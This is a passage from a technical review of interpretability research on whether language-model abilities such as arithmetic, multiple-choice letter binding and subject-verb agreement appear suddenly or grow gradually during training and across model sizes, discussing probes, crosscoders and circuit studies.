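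The finished model's errors support the same conclusion. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had slightly more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The strength of the existing parts therefore seems to matter more than whether they are present, although the difference was small.

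### Many rules or one algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly computation in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied addition of numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, they could approximate the vector for a number *a* from nine quantities: *a* itself, and the sine and cosine of 2π*a*/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. As *a* increases, the first quantity grows in a straight line and each sine and cosine pair moves around a circle, so together they trace a kind of helix.

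On a dial, adding two numbers means adding their angles. When T is 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 27 is at 252 degrees and 35 is at 180. The angles add up to 432 degrees, the same position as 72 degrees, which represents 2, the last digit of 27 + 35 = 62. The dial for T = 100 gives the last two digits, and the straight-line part can distinguish 62 from 162. Researchers first found this method, known as the Clock algorithm, in tiny transformers trained on modular addition.

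In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark divide addition into three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the final position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. To test whether the model uses the helix, they patched their nine-quantity approximation of a number into a run on a different sum. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual vector and 3.09 for an approximation built from powers of a.

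This is good evidence for the representation but weaker evidence for the algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the MLPs combine two helices into a third, and the helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama than in the other models. They accept that the Clock algorithm could be one of several methods a model uses together.

The two studies may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to one position on the dial for T = 10 would look like a rule for results that end in 8. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with combinations of straight lines and waves, the neurons kept about 75% of their performance. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that such periodic features are only part of a more complicated mechanism.

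The disagreement affects how suddenly we should expect arithmetic to appear. A model can learn independent rules one at a time, and each would make it a little more accurate. But the stages of the Clock algorithm depend on each other, so the ability could appear abruptly when the last stage begins to work.

### How arithmetic develops during training

Nikankin and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final model's heuristic neurons that already followed their final rules rose gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, the heuristic neurons shared with the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Disabling 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint, so the model is unlikely to have relied on a different mechanism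 earlier in this period.

The first of these checkpoints was also the earliest with good arithmetic performance, so the results show gradual growth after the ability appeared, but not how it began. The growth is also an average over thousands of neurons. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule once the overlap between its responses and the rule passed 60%, so individual neurons could have changed quickly at different times.

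More recent work follows how models represent numbers from the start of training. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. They used probes to predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from the model's embeddings. The probes' accuracy improved smoothly throughout the model's training. By the end, the probe for division by 10, which amounts to reading the last digit, was right for about 87% of numbers.

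These features seem to help the model add, though their growth does not show when it learned to do so. Fu and colleagues trained a second model on text with every number replaced by a random one, preserving only the numbers' overall frequencies. When they trained both models further on six- and nine-digit addition, the model first trained on normal text learned markedly faster. At least one useful ingredient of addition can therefore develop gradually from ordinary text, as the strengthening account predicts.

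Periodic peaks in the embeddings are not enough to show that this ingredient exists. Fu and colleagues found the same peaks in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, although their probes could not read any remainders from it. They also found the peaks in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the text. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence is stronger because they tested how the helix affects the answer.

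Addition can also appear suddenly, or not at all, in a model trained on nothing else. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on three-digit addition, with each number as a single token. With one standard optimiser, one of two runs grokked the task and the other never generalised. With nine-digit addition, where numbers span several tokens, the runs reached similar representations. How addition develops therefore depends on the training data and the tokenizer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* does not cover models that read numbers one digit at a time.

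An arithmetic circuit found at a particular checkpoint is also hard to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, from five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLPs, disabling a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, depending on the method. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example.

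This is roughly what we would expect if different sums rely on different rules. It also suggests that a model does not need new layers or heads devoted to arithmetic. The MLPs involved already serve other tasks, and the change is more likely to be in the neurons inside them. Li and Subramani tried to follow their circuits through the training of OLMo-2-1B, but its accuracy was around chance for most of training, so they could learn little from ablations about the period before the ability appeared. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) reports three phases of arithmetic accuracy that correspond to phases in the loss, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone when the parts formed.

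The strengthening account fits arithmetic better, though the evidence for it is fairly good for the growth after onset and weak for the onset itself. Researchers could test the onset by disabling the relevant neurons in Pythia before step 23,000 and measuring the log-probability of the right answer. A small drop while accuracy was still near zero would show that the rules were already contributing.

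### How a model chooses a letter

Researchers used to test language models on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the full answers. Many tests now list the options in the prompt and require a letter. The model has to decide which option is right and then produce the matching letter. This second step is known as symbol binding.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, separated this step from knowledge with a task that requires almost none. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours labelled A to D. Every model in the study could produce the word "yellow" with 100% accuracy when there were no letters, so if a model fails the version with letters, the format must be the problem. The researchers also used MMLU and HellaSwag, which require knowledge or common sense as well.

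Researchers looked for where the model chooses the letter by asking it the same question twice, with the right answer at A in the first prompt and at B in the second. They then copied the vector at the final position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In OLMo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, this began to switch the answer from A to B decisively at layer 24. A single attention head was responsible for the effect in that layer.

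Heads in later layers, mainly 26, 27 and 29, then raised the chosen letter above the others. Only one to four of the 32 heads in each layer had a noticeable effect. The MLPs raised all four letters by similar amounts, so they helped the model answer with a letter but not choose the right one. The important layers were largely the same for all three datasets, though accuracy differed widely between them. This suggests that the model uses one general mechanism for both easy and hard questions.

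The mechanism is less direct when the labels are unusual. If the options are labelled Q, Z, R and X, OLMo first gives some probability to A, B, C and D, which do not appear in the prompt. It switches to the correct set of letters only at layer 29.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined earlier positions in the prompt in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Immediately after the last option, a probe could identify the winning option. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the options in place, the probe at that point still found the winning option's position, but not its letter. Just before the answer, it found the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach the letter later.

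The causal evidence makes this division less clear. Wong and colleagues found that patching the part of the vector their probe used to identify the winner had almost no effect immediately after the last option but a large effect at the final token before the answer. They also patched a simpler signal, stored after each option, that marks the option as right or wrong. This recovered about 75–87% of the effect in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen when they matched the options by letter, but the recovery was near zero or negative when they matched them by content. The signal for the right option may therefore already have some connection with its letter before the final binding step.

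### When does the binding step appear?

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested checkpoints of the base version of OLMo 7B on the colour task. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, its accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100%. Some checkpoints that had mastered the colour task still did poorly on the harder datasets, so the model had learned to use the format before it could answer many of the questions.

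This again looks like the mixed case, with binding as the new part. Copying a colour from the prompt is simple, and the model could probably do it well before it could attach the right letter. However, the researchers reported their check without letters only for the finished models, so this order is an inference.

The rise in accuracy may also exaggerate how suddenly binding developed. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right letter had the highest score of the four, however small its lead. Suppose the right letter always leads the other three by 0.2 in logits. Accuracy is then 100%, but the right letter gets only

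e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 3) ≈ 0.29

of the probability shared by the four letters, barely more than the 0.25 it would get from guessing. In OLMo, the lead was indeed small at steps 100,000 and 200,000, and widened substantially only with much more training. Under a continuous metric, the same ability would look later and more gradual.

The checkpoint results therefore tentatively support a new binding step. The heads could have begun to favour the right letter before step 80,000 while other preferences, such as a bias towards A, hid their effect. A direct test would copy the attention patterns of the letter-choosing heads from step 100,000 into the model at step 80,000, as Baherwani and colleagues did for their simpler tasks. If the earlier model then chose the right letters, those patterns would contain what it had been missing.

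### Can a missing binding step explain flat exam scores?

Suppose a model can identify the right option for a fraction k of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. Suppose also that it binds its choice to the correct letter with probability b, and otherwise produces a random letter. Its expected score is

1/4 + (3/4)bk

If b is 0, the score stays at 25% even if k grows from 0.2 to 0.4. When b then rises to 1, the score rises to 55%, and most of that gain comes from knowledge the model already had. Knowledge and binding multiply, like the skills in a composite task, so a sudden rise in either can suddenly raise the score.

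A continuous metric does not solve this problem if it is based on the letters. A model that cannot bind answers to letters gives the correct letter an average probability of 0.25, even when it can identify the right answer. So the flat scores that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval while loss was above about 2.2 do not show that the models lacked the knowledge. The same models improved from the start on TriviaQA, where they answered factual questions without options.

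But a missing ability to bind answers to letters is unlikely to explain the whole threshold. GSM8K doesn't require letters, yet scores on it began to rise at about the same loss. MMLU scores also rose gradually, whereas a quick change in binding should have made all the models' existing knowledge usable at once. And if RACE was also scored by letter, the early gains there mean that the models could already bind answers to letters well before the threshold.

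The best check would be to score the same checkpoints by letter and by the full text of each answer. If models gain the knowledge before they learn to answer by letter, the full-text score should rise above chance before the letter score does. Results on the colour task allow this comparison for finished models, and their failures there do come from the format. The falling loss that Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured on ARC-Challenge cannot replace this check, because it covers only the correct answers.

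Scoring the full text can also mislead, because an answer can have a low probability if it is long or oddly worded. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) finds that some tasks favour scoring letters while others favour scoring full answers, so neither method gives a neutral measure of knowledge. Letter scores can also overstate what a model knows. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports high accuracy from models that saw the options but not the question. A model might, for example, pick the one even number when the other three options are odd.

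A late binding step is thus a well-supported explanation for a flat score on the colour task and a plausible partial explanation for flat scores on exams. To prove it for a particular exam, researchers would need to compare the two scores over training and show that the model could tell right answers from wrong ones before it could name their letters.

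## Can an ability be read from a model's activations before the model shows it?

Researchers can sometimes read the information behind an ability from a model's activations before the model shows the ability. The clearest case comes from *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tracked subject-verb agreement in Pythia-6.9B through training. At step 512 of 143,000, the model still performed at chance when choosing between verbs such as "is" and "are" to follow phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". But a probe on its activations could already tell almost every time whether the subject was singular or plural.

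The strengthening account predicts this for the information itself. But the model may not have been using that information yet, so the part that turns it into the right verb could still be new.

### Following an ability with probes

Researchers start with examples labelled for a property, such as sentences marked by whether the subject is singular or plural, and run every checkpoint on them. They train a new probe on each checkpoint's activations, test it on examples it has not seen, and compare its accuracy with the model's score at that checkpoint on a task that needs the property. Each checkpoint needs a new probe because the directions that encode a property can change during training. If probes succeed at two checkpoints, the information was present at both, but the model may have stored it differently.

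| When the probe first succeeds | What this suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model can do the task | The information did not first appear at the onset | The probe may have learned the property itself |
| At the same time | The model may have built the part that computes the information at the onset | The checkpoints may be too far apart to show which came first |
| After the model can do the task | The model does not need the information in the form that the probe reads | A simple probe can miss information that the model stores in a complicated form |

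An early success counts against a new mechanism only if that mechanism was supposed to compute the information.

### When does a high probe score mean something?

A probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on with 85% accuracy may have learned only which label each word usually has. To check, a researcher can train another probe on a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary has a fixed random label, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words.

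If the control probe scores 80%, the original probe's 85% shows very little about grammar. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, is only 5 percentage points. A probe with 75% accuracy and a control score of 35% would give much better evidence, because its selectivity is 40 points.

Selectivity can also rise without the probe improving. If the probe's accuracy stays at 85% throughout training while the control score falls from 80% to 60%, selectivity rises from 5 to 25 points. The activations may just have lost information about individual words, so it helps to look at both scores.

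An untrained model is another control. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) found that probes on BERT scored above 60% on parts of speech and on coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) before training began. Every word starts with a random but fixed vector, which a probe can memorise. More flexible probes make this problem worse. In a pilot study for *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), probes with an extra layer came close to their highest scores on some tasks even on an untrained model.

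Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the probe. This includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself, so a probe that has memorised thousands of separate words has a long codelength. A short codelength means that the property is easy to read from the activations.

### Early studies found grammar first

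Liu and colleagues trained their own copy of RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT, and tested about 62 checkpoints over a million training steps. On grammatical properties such as parts of speech, 97% of the overall improvement in probe scores came within the first 20% of training. Facts and common sense took longer. On most tests where it filled the blank in sentences such as "You can use ___ to bathe your dog", the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. It mostly failed to learn the reasoning tasks, such as comparing the sizes of two objects. The order of learning was similar when the researchers trained on only encyclopedia articles, only news or only stories.

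Only the tests of grammar allow a comparison between probes and behaviour. The probes reached 97% of their best average score after 20% of training, while the model's preference for grammatical sentences on BLiMP took 36% of training to reach the same mark. However, BLiMP tests different properties from the probes, and the model learned some of them, including subject-verb agreement, at least as quickly as the probes improved. The 97% mark also shows when learning was nearly complete, which is little evidence of when it began.

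"Subspace Chronicles" covers the start of training in more detail. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used five seeds of BERT and added 29 early checkpoints to the 29 already public. Probe scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of 2 million. Scores for parts of speech and text topic came within 10% of their final values by about 10,000 steps, while those for grammatical dependencies and coreference took about 100,000. Scores for recognising names kept improving after that, mainly for open-ended groups such as people and organisations.

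The researchers also measured how far the probes' directions turned between successive checkpoints. They turned by about 45 degrees during the steep phase and still by 5 to 20 degrees near the end of training. For parts of speech, codelength kept falling after the probe's score had levelled off. The model's internal representations can therefore change considerably while the score stays stable. Models with different seeds stored the same property in almost unrelated directions, more than 80 degrees apart, but usually at similar depths.

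These results fit gradual growth better than the sudden appearance of finished parts. However, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their study as correlational. It shows when information became easier to read, but cannot show whether BERT needed that information for any particular ability.

### Why can a probe succeed while the model fails?

A probe and a model's output can disagree because they use the same activations in different ways. A transformer's last step uses a table called the readout, which holds one vector for every token. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and that token's readout vector. Whether the model prefers "are" to "is" therefore depends on the difference between the readout vectors of those two words.

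Suppose the final vector is (1, 3) after a plural subject and (−1, 3) after a singular one. A probe can tell the two apart from the first number alone. The model's choice depends on the readout as well:

| Readout vector of "are" minus that of "is" | Lead of "are" after a plural subject | Lead of "are" after a singular subject | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 1 | 50% |
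| (4, 1) | 7 | −1 | 100% |

In the first two cases the model always answers "are", so it is right half the time. Accuracy jumps to 100% once the first number in the readout difference passes 3, even if that number grows smoothly and the final vectors never change.

He and colleagues tested how much of the delay comes from the readout by decoding one checkpoint's final vectors with the readouts of other checkpoints. On the vectors from step 512, even the best readout from the middle of Pythia-6.9B's training chose the correct verb no more often than chance, so a slow readout is unlikely to explain the whole delay. The vectors encoded whether the subject was singular or plural, but in directions that these readouts did not use to choose between the verbs.

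The readout mattered more for predicting ordinary text. When the researchers applied the readout from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's vectors from step 256, the loss fell by 1.50, so the model typically gave the right token about 4.5 times as much probability as before. With vectors from step 512, the loss fell by only 0.15.

The probe result for agreement is fairly convincing because He and colleagues used several controls. Probes given only the prompt's tokens, or random numbers in place of activations, scored near chance. No noun appeared in both the training and test sets, so the probe could not succeed by memorising nouns.

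The result also implies that some attention heads were already passing information about the subject to later positions. In "The keys to the cabinet", the probe reads the vector at "cabinet", but the subject is "keys", and only attention moves information between positions. The heads need not have singled out the subject, because evenly spread attention also passes on a little information about every earlier word.

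He and colleagues then changed the readout's learning rate in small models with 31 million parameters. When the readout learned faster, its features peaked earlier, and the gap between the probe and the model's output was smaller early on. The gap closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the other runs. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. This is causal evidence that a slow readout can delay when information appears in the output. However, each setting was run only once, and the task was predicting how common the next token is, which is much simpler than agreement.

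Pythia's readout changed most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. That is close to when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so some of the sudden improvement in loss they measured could come from the change in the readout. They also measured attention patterns, which do not pass through the readout, so it cannot explain that evidence. A slow readout also cannot easily explain abilities that appear much later, because the model's outputs already matched the probes on several tasks by then.

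### Do features appear suddenly, rotate or grow?

A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe. Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for recurring patterns in the activations without choosing one first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by reading the texts that activate them.

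Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, applied a sparse autoencoder to 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B as they processed questions from MMLU and a harder version of it. They fitted the autoencoder to the final checkpoint, had a language model label its features, and counted how many were active at earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps, and ended above 99%. Across finished models of different sizes, the share rose from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million.

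The method could produce these jumps even if no new features formed suddenly. Since the dictionary describes the final model, a feature that existed earlier in a different direction would count as missing. The autoencoder also allowed only one active feature per question, so a feature that strengthened gradually would stay at zero until it was stronger than all the others.

The comparison between sizes has a similar problem. Sawmya and colleagues first rotated each smaller model's activations to match those of the largest model, and one measure of the match also rose sharply at 410 million parameters. Some features that seemed missing may therefore have been present but badly aligned.

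The active features also do not indicate that a model can answer the questions. Du and colleagues reported that even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU. A feature that responds to questions about Newton's laws may help a model recognise the subject, but that is not enough to pick the right answer.

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder with a single dictionary fitted to several checkpoints at once. It handles changes of direction better because each feature has a separate vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present, so researchers can follow the same feature as it rotates, grows or fades.

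In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study subject-verb agreement in three open models with about a billion parameters each. Pythia-1B's accuracy on BLiMP's subject-verb agreement tests rose from about 50% after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion. For each feature, the researchers estimated how much setting it to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb, then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total over three checkpoints.

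| What the feature responds to in Pythia-1B | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and word endings. Features for whole grammatical classes became important later, some long after accuracy had levelled off. The feature for plural nouns had little effect at 1 billion tokens and much more at 4 billion, when the model had mastered agreement. This fits the new-mechanism account. But the feature for "-ans" was already contributing at 1 billion tokens, so at least some useful parts were in place before the model mastered agreement. The model seems to have kept the ability while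 the features behind it changed.

The shares do not measure the size of an effect, and three checkpoints are too few to tell whether a feature grew gradually or appeared at once. The researchers also chose the checkpoints partly for the jump in accuracy, which made some match between features and ability likely.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also tracked features with crosscoders. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones appeared later. The researchers divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase, and report causal links between the features and task performance. The shared starting point looks abrupt, but a feature may still take a long time to become useful after it begins to form.

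Whether a feature seems to appear or disappear during training can depend on which checkpoints researchers include. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to Pythia-1B's readout and found that 24% of features peaked early and then faded. When they left out checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

### Changes in the overall geometry

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured how a model uses its whole activation space. They calculated the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. If the activations spread equally over four directions, the effective rank is 4. If one direction accounts for 97% of the spread and the other three for 1% each, it is about 1.2.

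Li and colleagues found that, during training, the activations of Pythia and OLMo models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters first varied along fewer directions, then along many more. The expansion coincided with peak memorisation of short token sequences. They also show that these phases can arise from ordinary next-token training when some tokens are much more common than others and the activation vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

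Broad changes of this kind can therefore occur without any specific new circuit. Effective rank is also a weak indicator of a particular ability, because a circuit that uses a few directions would hardly change the rank. A probe or a crosscoder is much better suited to finding such a circuit.

### Can a little extra training bring the ability out?

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a particular task, offers a behavioural test for hidden abilities. If a model scores at chance but improves quickly after a little fine-tuning, it probably already had much of what the task requires. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) applied this test to MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks models to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The abilities appeared in less capable models after fine-tuning than with only a few examples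 in the prompt.

The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could accurately predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. A model's response to fine-tuning is therefore a useful sign of how close it is to showing the ability without fine-tuning.

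This favours the strengthening account, but fine-tuning can also teach something new. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from several checkpoints, and it could reach its final performance on parts of speech even from random weights. For question answering, it needed more than 20,000 steps of pre-training before fine-tuning gave usable results. Success after fine-tuning therefore needs a control, as a probe's score does. It is good evidence of a hidden ability only if a model with less pre-training fails after fine-tuning on the same data.

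On multiple-choice tests, fine-tuning might mainly teach a model to match its answer to the right letter, but that cannot explain the shift on GSM8K, which is not multiple-choice. There, fine-tuning might strengthen existing skills in arithmetic and reading, or teach the model how to combine them. Fine-tuning also shifted the onset without eliminating it, which suggests that the weakest models lacked something they could not easily learn from the fine-tuning data.

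### Does the model use what a probe can read?

The main objection to probing, as Kendiukhov (2025) explains in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. Control tasks do not address this objection, but researchers can address it by intervening on the model, for example by removing the directions the probe uses and measuring how the model's predictions change.

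*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer that requires no removal. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, the researchers measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the activations along the directions a probe uses. Their measure, Concept Energy, is the probe's score minus a control probe's score, where each doubling of sensitivity above the expected share adds one. For example, if the probe's directions make up 1% of the activation space but account for 4% of the loss's total sensitivity, they have four times the expected share and score 2. If the control probe's directions also make up 1% of the space but account for 2% of the sensitivity, they score 1, so the Concept Energy is 1.

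Concept Energy comes closer than a probe's accuracy to showing whether the model uses a direction, because small changes along the direction would not affect the loss if the later layers ignored it. Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's selectivity rose most steeply for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger one. For subject-verb agreement, it also peaked before BLiMP accuracy rose most steeply.

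The order supports gradual preparation before the ability appears, but the comparison slightly favours that result because Wang and colleagues compared the earliest clear peak in Concept Energy, even when later peaks followed, with the steepest rise in the other measures. The same directions may also carry other information that affects the loss, so the loss being sensitive to them does not prove that the model was using the property for agreement.

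He and colleagues came closer to a causal test of agreement itself. They took Pythia-1B's final vectors from step 1,000 and decoded them with an approximate copy of the fully trained readout, rebuilt from crosscoder features. The decoded verb was right 90% of the time. Removing the eight most important features lowered accuracy to 49%, while removing eight comparable random features left it at 93%. Using only the eight most important features gave 94%.

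A few directions in the early vectors therefore held enough information for the trained readout to choose the verb. But the researchers supplied a part from later in training, as in the experiments with later attention patterns. The result shows what that part could do with the early model's activations, but not that the early model already used them this way.

To find out, researchers could remove the information about whether the subject is singular or plural from an early checkpoint's activations and measure how much the model's preference between the two verbs shifts. In the example with a readout difference of (2, 1), "are" leads by 5 after a plural subject and by 1 after a singular one. With that information removed, it would lead by 3 in both cases. Accuracy would stay at 50%, but the shift would show that the information was already moving the model's preference towards the right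 verb, as the strengthening account predicts. With a difference of (0, 1), removing the information would not change the preference, and the part of the readout that uses it would still have to form.

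## Do larger models contain circuits that smaller ones lack?

Researchers first defined emergence by comparing models of different sizes, but most of the evidence about mechanisms comes from following one model through training. When a large model has an ability that a small one lacks, the small model could be missing a circuit, or it could have the circuit in a form too weak to produce the ability.

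| Why the small model fails | What training many small models would show | What the inside of a failed small model would show |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit is too large for it | Every model fails, however long it trains | No working circuit |
| It could hold the circuit, but training rarely finds it | A few models succeed | No working circuit, although successful models of the same size have one |
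| It has the circuit in a weaker form | Most models show slight progress under a continuous metric | Removing the parts slightly lowers the probability of the right answer |

A smaller model might lack a circuit because the circuit is too large to fit in it, or because training rarely finds the circuit at that size. In either case, the larger model would have a mechanism that the smaller one lacks, as the new-mechanism account holds. If the smaller model has a weaker form of the same circuit, that fits the strengthening account. The ability has a true minimum model size only if the circuit is too large for smaller models.

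On simple tasks, large and small models mostly use similar circuits. There is much less evidence about tasks that only the larger models can do. There are examples of all three cases.

### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, extracted circuits from Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters throughout training, and tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion. Their four tasks included subject-verb agreement and indirect object identification (choosing "Mary" over the repeated name "John"). In the greater-than task, a model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In the gendered pronoun task, it should prefer "he" to "she" after "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't".

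For each task and checkpoint, the researchers looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when they corrupted all the others. The smallest model never learned indirect object identification, but otherwise the models ended training with similar scores. Models of different sizes also learned each task after about the same amount of text, and the heads used in the circuits appeared at similar points in training.

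| Type of head | What it does | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Continues a repeated sequence | Soon after 2 billion tokens |
| Successor | Favours the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday" | At a similar time |
| Name-mover | Attends to the right name and copies it | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the probability of a name that has already occurred | Over a similar period, but at varying speeds |

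The greater-than ability appeared immediately after the induction heads, and indirect object identification appeared with the name-mover heads or just after them. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned indirect object identification fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model.

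Individual heads did not always keep their functions. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head lost its function to another head. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided indirect object identification into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on which name it is and where it occurred, and the last group uses this information to favour the other name. For each step, the researchers compared the damage from ablating the relevant heads with the damage from ablating every component that could have affected that step. The relevant heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70% in the last step. These shares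 stayed fairly stable after the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that models of different sizes can share an algorithm, but weak evidence about abilities that depend on size. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, so they were unlikely to find a circuit that only large models have. The one exception was the smallest model, which failed to identify the indirect object, and they left it out of their analysis of the algorithm.

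### Is a bigger circuit a new circuit?

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit ranged from 0.6 for the gendered-pronoun task to 0.9 for the greater-than task. But a larger model may simply divide the same work among more heads.

A circuit can also grow while taking up a smaller share of the model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, on one task, circuits included 29–32% of the connections in Pythia-70M but only 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4B. Judging by the layer and head counts that Yin and Steinhardt list, the larger model has about 7.6 times as many heads and MLPs, and so more than 50 times as many possible connections. Its circuits therefore contain several times as many connections as the smaller model's.

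*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that roughly 17–19% of attention heads had an identifiable special function in models with 124 to 410 million parameters, so the number of specialised heads grew with the total number of heads. However, the study sorted heads into functions researchers already knew, so it would have missed a new kind of head in a larger model.

The Pythia models may also be similar partly because they share an architecture and training text. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models of about a billion parameters with different architectures. All three formed induction and previous-token heads within the first 0.3–2% of training, but they used different circuits for tasks that combine several operations.

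### Weaker and later versions in small models

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied one of these building blocks by measuring how strongly heads attend to the previous token. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. At every size, this attention began to rise sharply around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. In larger models it rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

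The smaller models therefore had the same kind of head in a weaker form. It formed in different layers, even in models of the same size trained with different random seeds, so its position is a poor guide to whether two models share a mechanism. Trott did not measure how these heads affect predictions, so a weaker attention pattern may not mean a proportionately weaker contribution to them.

A small model can also acquire part of a circuit much later than a large one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compared OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on prompts containing labelled examples. In some prompts each label occurred twice, and in others every label was unique. From the first checkpoint tested, at 42 billion training tokens, both models copied recurring labels. By then the 7-billion-parameter model had also mostly stopped giving labels on the unique-label prompts. The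 smaller model still gave a label on 60% of those prompts at 315 billion tokens, but on only 13% at 839 billion.

The smaller model could therefore learn to withhold a label, but it needed at least 7.5 times as much text. If both models had stopped training at 300 billion tokens, withholding a label would have looked like an ability that only the larger model could acquire. The comparison used one training run per size and thirty prompts of each kind, so the exact gap is uncertain.

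### Do small models plan the next word?

The best comparison of model internals for an ability that depends on size is *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which covers five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which is correct only because the next word will be "accountant".

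The two smallest models always chose "a". Accuracy on examples that need "an" rose smoothly in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and exceeded 80% at 14 billion. In a similar task, smaller models computed the right number but did not use it in time to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

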